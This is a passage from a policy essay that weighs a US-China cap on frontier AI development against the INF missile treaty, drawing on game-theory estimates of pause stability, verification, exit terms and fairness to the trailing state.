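Leavy makes the opposite complaint. Leavy argues that a country can win the AI race by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan endangers both. Inspectors, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model are hard to reconcile with open weights, so American developers would leave the open-weight market to Chinese ones. They would also slow down at the frontier.

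This is a strong objection to a slowdown by the United States alone. In the simple version of Gan's model, a leader that stops loses most of its ten-point lead within six months. A leader that slows down can stay ahead only if it still moves at least as fast as the follower's own research.

The objection that a cap is lopsided is weaker if both countries accept the same rules. China has the stronger open-weight models, so it would lose more from shared limits on releasing them. American critics and Chinese commentators can both be right, because they are describing different caps. A slowdown by one country favours the other, while a freeze by both favours whichever is ahead. Some of the suspicion may also be reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because a rival made it.

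### Where the comparison with missiles breaks down

Unlike a Pershing II, which threatened Moscow but not the country that built it, an AI system that escaped human control could harm its own developer first. If the leading state did not build such a system, the trailing state would avoid both a stronger rival and a possible disaster. The leading state would give up less than it seems to, because it would also avoid a danger to itself.

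In Gan's example, each state's payoff is 1.5 higher if both pause than if both race, and 0.9 of this comes from the lower risk of catastrophe. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. Gan's payoffs only partly support this claim. Both states prefer a joint pause to a race, but, without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

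A very large danger can even undermine an agreement. A state deters cheating by threatening to restart development, but it may prefer not to carry out that threat if a race would probably end in disaster. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's much higher risk estimates, which imply an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if both states race from the start, no amount of monitoring deters cheating during the first six months of a pause. After that, the states have done enough safety research to make the threat believable. All of this matters only to governments that believe in the danger, and a Chinese official who thinks American companies exaggerate it will see a cap mainly as a loss.

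AI also has far more civilian value than missiles. Scrapping SS-20s took nothing away from Soviet hospitals or factories. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) assumes that unrestricted AI development would bring a substantial and lasting increase in economic growth, which a cap would delay for everyone. A country can therefore give up more by forgoing a planned model than by forgoing a planned missile. It is hard to say whether the United States or China would lose more. American companies would use their expensive data centres less, while China would lose growth that it might have counted on to catch up.

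Cancelling the Pershing II, as the United States offered to do, would not have slowed the production of SS-20s. A halt by the leading AI state would slow its rival even if the rival promised nothing, because the rival would have less to copy. If Gan's estimate of diffusion is anywhere near correct, this effect is considerable. It gives the leading state some protection, but China would also bear part of the burden of an American pause it had not agreed to.

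Inspectors in 1988 could watch soldiers destroy a missile and count the ones that remained. This method would not work for an AI model, because its owner can copy it in secret and inspectors cannot judge its capability by looking at it. A cap on computing power is easier to check, but a country with better data and algorithms could still end up well ahead under the same limit.

The terms for ending a cap may matter as much as the cap itself. Finke examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces and the environment, and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly cover what happens when one country wants to leave early. The lack of such conditions was less of a problem in 1987, because neither superpower planned to use the banned missiles again. But many supporters of a cap on AI want to lift it once researchers have made advanced systems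 safe.

The terms for ending a freeze determine whether the trailing state stays behind. If lifting the freeze requires the leading state's consent, it could become permanent. If the freeze expires automatically, the country with more chips could pull ahead as soon as it ends. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation, set up at the start of the freeze, would specify the conditions for developing AI safely. Countries could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct. China would probably want equal votes in the organisation before agreeing to wait for its decision.

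### Making a cap easier to accept

The simplest way to answer the charge that a cap is unfair is to set it above the leading state's present level, or at least high enough for the trailing state to catch up. The governments could then raise it in stages, as Finke suggests for a limit on computing power. Neither government would have to destroy anything, and the agreement would not keep either one behind. It would be hard to persuade a U.S. president who believes that whoever wins the AI race will win overall.

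Parity would also make cheating harder to deter. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind and relies entirely on its own research needs only 4.4 months to catch up, instead of 12, if it has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either state would pay for in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement would become possible again. If the two states are equal in capability as well, the outcome depends on how long a lead a cheater would need. A pause could last about a year if only a 12-month lead were decisive, but it could not begin if six months were enough.

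The fairest cap is therefore also the hardest to police, which strengthens the case for developing cheap and reliable inspection before the two countries are equally advanced in AI.

Shared benefits could compensate a state for waiting. The United States might sell China chips for civilian use or give it access to American models. But more chips would shorten the time China would need to make a secret advance, and access to models would make distillation easier. Sharing medical discoveries or other results would be safer, though worth less to a government that wants its own industry. Reagan's offer to share SDI did not persuade Gorbachev to accept the program.

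Safety research is easier to share. Gan calculates that the agreement in the main example could last 25.5 months instead of 18.9 if both states did as much safety research as the leader and could verify this. The pause would become safer, so each side would have more to lose by breaking it. Gan assumes that safety research does not improve capability, which may not always be true.

Inspections should follow the same rules in both countries, as they did under the INF Treaty, but the same rules can have unequal effects. An American laboratory probably has more secrets worth stealing, while a Chinese one may fear that inspectors will help Washington enforce its export controls. Gan's cost of monitoring includes money and staff but not the risk that inspectors will learn secrets, which Coe and Vaynman think makes arms control rare. Including that risk could raise the cost and shorten the agreement.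 Both governments could reduce the risk by letting inspectors count chips and check training records without seeing the models.

A limit could also depend on how dangerous a system is instead of which country is ahead. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two countries to trust each other. If a model showed a specified dangerous ability, its developer would have to stop, whichever country it was in. The United States would probably have to stop first because its models are ahead, so China would have little reason to call the rule a way of keeping it in second place. China might still object if American officials chose the warning signs.
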